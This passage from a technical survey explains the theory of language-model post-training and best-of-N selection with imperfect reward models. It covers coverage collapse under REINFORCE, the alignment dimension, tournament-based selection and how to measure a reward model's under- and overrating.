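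Better pre-training doesn't avoid the coverage limit in general either. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no pre-training method can guarantee that a base model which often fails still gives every correct response a usable probability. In the worst case, a training set too small to reach error $\varepsilon$ also leaves the likelihood quantile at $\varepsilon$ no better than random guessing. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training already reaches that error.

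A checker that also grades partial responses removes the barrier. Training can then find the correct response one token at a time, so the exponential term $K^H$ becomes $HK$, which is 200 in the example instead of $10^{20}$. The base model only needs to be reasonably likely to produce the correct next token after a correct beginning.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compare Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500. The trained model has higher likelihood quantiles over most of the range, but both estimates are zero on the hardest prompts. This is consistent with the barrier but doesn't prove that it applies, since an estimate of zero doesn't rule out rare successes.

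Training can also lose good coverage that the base model already has. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove this for REINFORCE, the basic method from which the widely used PPO and GRPO derive. In their example, the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, so best-of-N with a perfect scorer needs only a few draws. But before REINFORCE comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward, the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. This effect, which they call coverage collapse, happens even with exact gradients and while expected reward is rising.

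This can start at the first training step. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% and rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, so the expected reward is 0.865. If the model has a separate parameter for each response, REINFORCE changes each parameter at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. The rate is 0.027 for the best response and 0.060 for the second best. The second best response's parameter rises faster because that response is more common, and the best response's probability falls.

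A KL penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead penalise distance from the most recent version of the model and reset that reference after each round of training. If every round finds its exact optimum, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log C}{\eta t},$$

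where $C$ is the average over prompts of one over the base model's probability of an optimal response, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If the rounds are only approximately optimal but accurate enough, the model remains at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response on most prompts.

The bounds on total computation still depend on base coverage. For a linear model on fixed features, with rewards that are linear in the same features, the bounds on both samples and gradient steps are proportional to $C/\varepsilon^3$. The number of rounds grows only with $\log C$, but each round has to be accurate enough to preserve responses that may be very rare. If optimal responses are 100 times rarer, both bounds are about 100 times higher.

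Both papers assume that training uses the true reward. Training on an imperfect reward model adds no information about the true reward, so the limit on regret applies to the trained model too. If a rule then selects among the trained model's responses, $C$ and the reward-model error must be measured again, because both are defined relative to the model that produces the responses.

### Knowing the reward model's error

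It is hard to confirm that a reward model's error is small. If its score is off by 1 on just one response in 10,000, its root-mean-square error is already 0.01. To be 95% confident that such mistakes are no more common than that on a given prompt, evaluators would need to check about 30,000 labelled responses and find no mistakes.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study selection without a reward model. They assume that each response is either good or bad and that the true reward function belongs to a known class. They also assume that, for almost every prompt, the base model gives a good response with probability at least $p$. The learner sees $m$ training prompts, each with $N$ responses labelled good or bad. It then receives a new prompt with $N$ unlabelled responses and has to pick a good one.

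Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of labelled prompts and draws is enough for any desired accuracy exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite value of what they call the alignment dimension. This dimension is the largest number $d$ of response pairs, each belonging to some prompt, that the class can shatter. The class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, it contains a reward function that classifies all the winners as good and all the losers as bad.

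An infinite dimension defeats selection even with excellent coverage. Suppose the prompts are unrelated yes-or-no questions and the base model answers each at random. Half of its responses are good, so the natural comparator has a coverage coefficient of only 2. But labels on old questions reveal nothing about new ones. In the general proof, the target contains $d$ pairs with randomly chosen winners, and the chance of picking a bad response is at least

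$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{mN^2}{d}\right)$$

on average. With 1,000 training prompts, 10 responses per prompt and 10 million pairs, that is 49.5%, almost the same as for a single draw.

Conversely, selection can be easy even when the rewards are impossible to learn. Suppose every prompt has the same two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern. No amount of training data reveals the second response's reward on a new prompt. But a rule that returns the first response whenever it appears, and the second otherwise, is right whenever the batch contains a good response, so the alignment dimension is zero.

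Fitting a reward function and then picking the highest-scoring response can fail on this class, because the fitted function may overrate the second response on new prompts. A pessimistic rule, which accepts only responses that every reward function consistent with the data rates as good, can also fail. In another example, the two responses swap roles on one unknown prompt, and the rule may then accept nothing, even though the dimension is 1.

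The method that works for every finite dimension learns to compare responses. It trains on pairs with one good and one bad response, then runs a tournament among the $N$ candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If all comparisons between a good and a bad response are correct, each good response beats every bad one. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good response.

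The tournament needs about $N = \log(2/\varepsilon)/p$ draws and, ignoring logarithms, on the order of $dN^2/\varepsilon$ training prompts to fail at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that means 8 draws and about $1{,}300\,d$ prompts when $p = 0.5$, but 369 draws and about 2.7 million times $d$ prompts when $p = 0.01$. Poor coverage can therefore greatly increase the number of labelled prompts needed, although Hanneke and colleagues leave open how few would suffice. They also don't settle the cases of graded rewards or a true reward outside the class.

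### Allowing for the worst errors

An exact breakdown of regret shows what can make a particular reward model better than the worst case. With $\hat J$ for expected score, as before,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[r^* - \hat r\right] + \left(\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\hat r - r^*\right].$$

The first term is how much the reward model underrates the comparator, and the last is how much it overrates the responses the rule returns. The middle term is a difference in scores, so computing it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

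The two error terms sum to the average of $(w - \hat w)(r^* - \hat r)$ under the base model, where $w$ and $\hat w$ are the density ratios of the comparator and the rule. In the worst case derived earlier, the errors $r^* - \hat r$ are proportional to $w - \hat w$, and the sum is at most 0.14 when the error is 0.01 and both distributions have a coefficient of 100. If the correlation between the errors and $w - \hat w$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the limit falls to 0.014.

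The tail of the errors matters as well. Best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as likely, so it can't overrate its output by more than the average overrating of the worst $1/N$ of the base model's responses. Squared error alone limits this average to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit is far lower:

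| $N$ | Any errors of average size 0.01 | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.040 |

A random sample of base-model responses can't establish either property, because it includes few of the responses that best-of-N would return or that a demanding comparator would give. The overrating has to be measured on the responses that the rule returns. At $N = 1{,}000$, checking one returned response on each of 400 prompts takes 400,000 draws but only 400 labels. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the measured success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

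Measuring underrating requires examples of good responses. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time, collecting 400 correct solutions takes about 40,000 checks. This costs little with an automatic checker, but paying human experts to do it is expensive. Overrating also has to be measured again for larger $N$, because best-of-N returns responses from a higher part of the score distribution, where the errors may differ.
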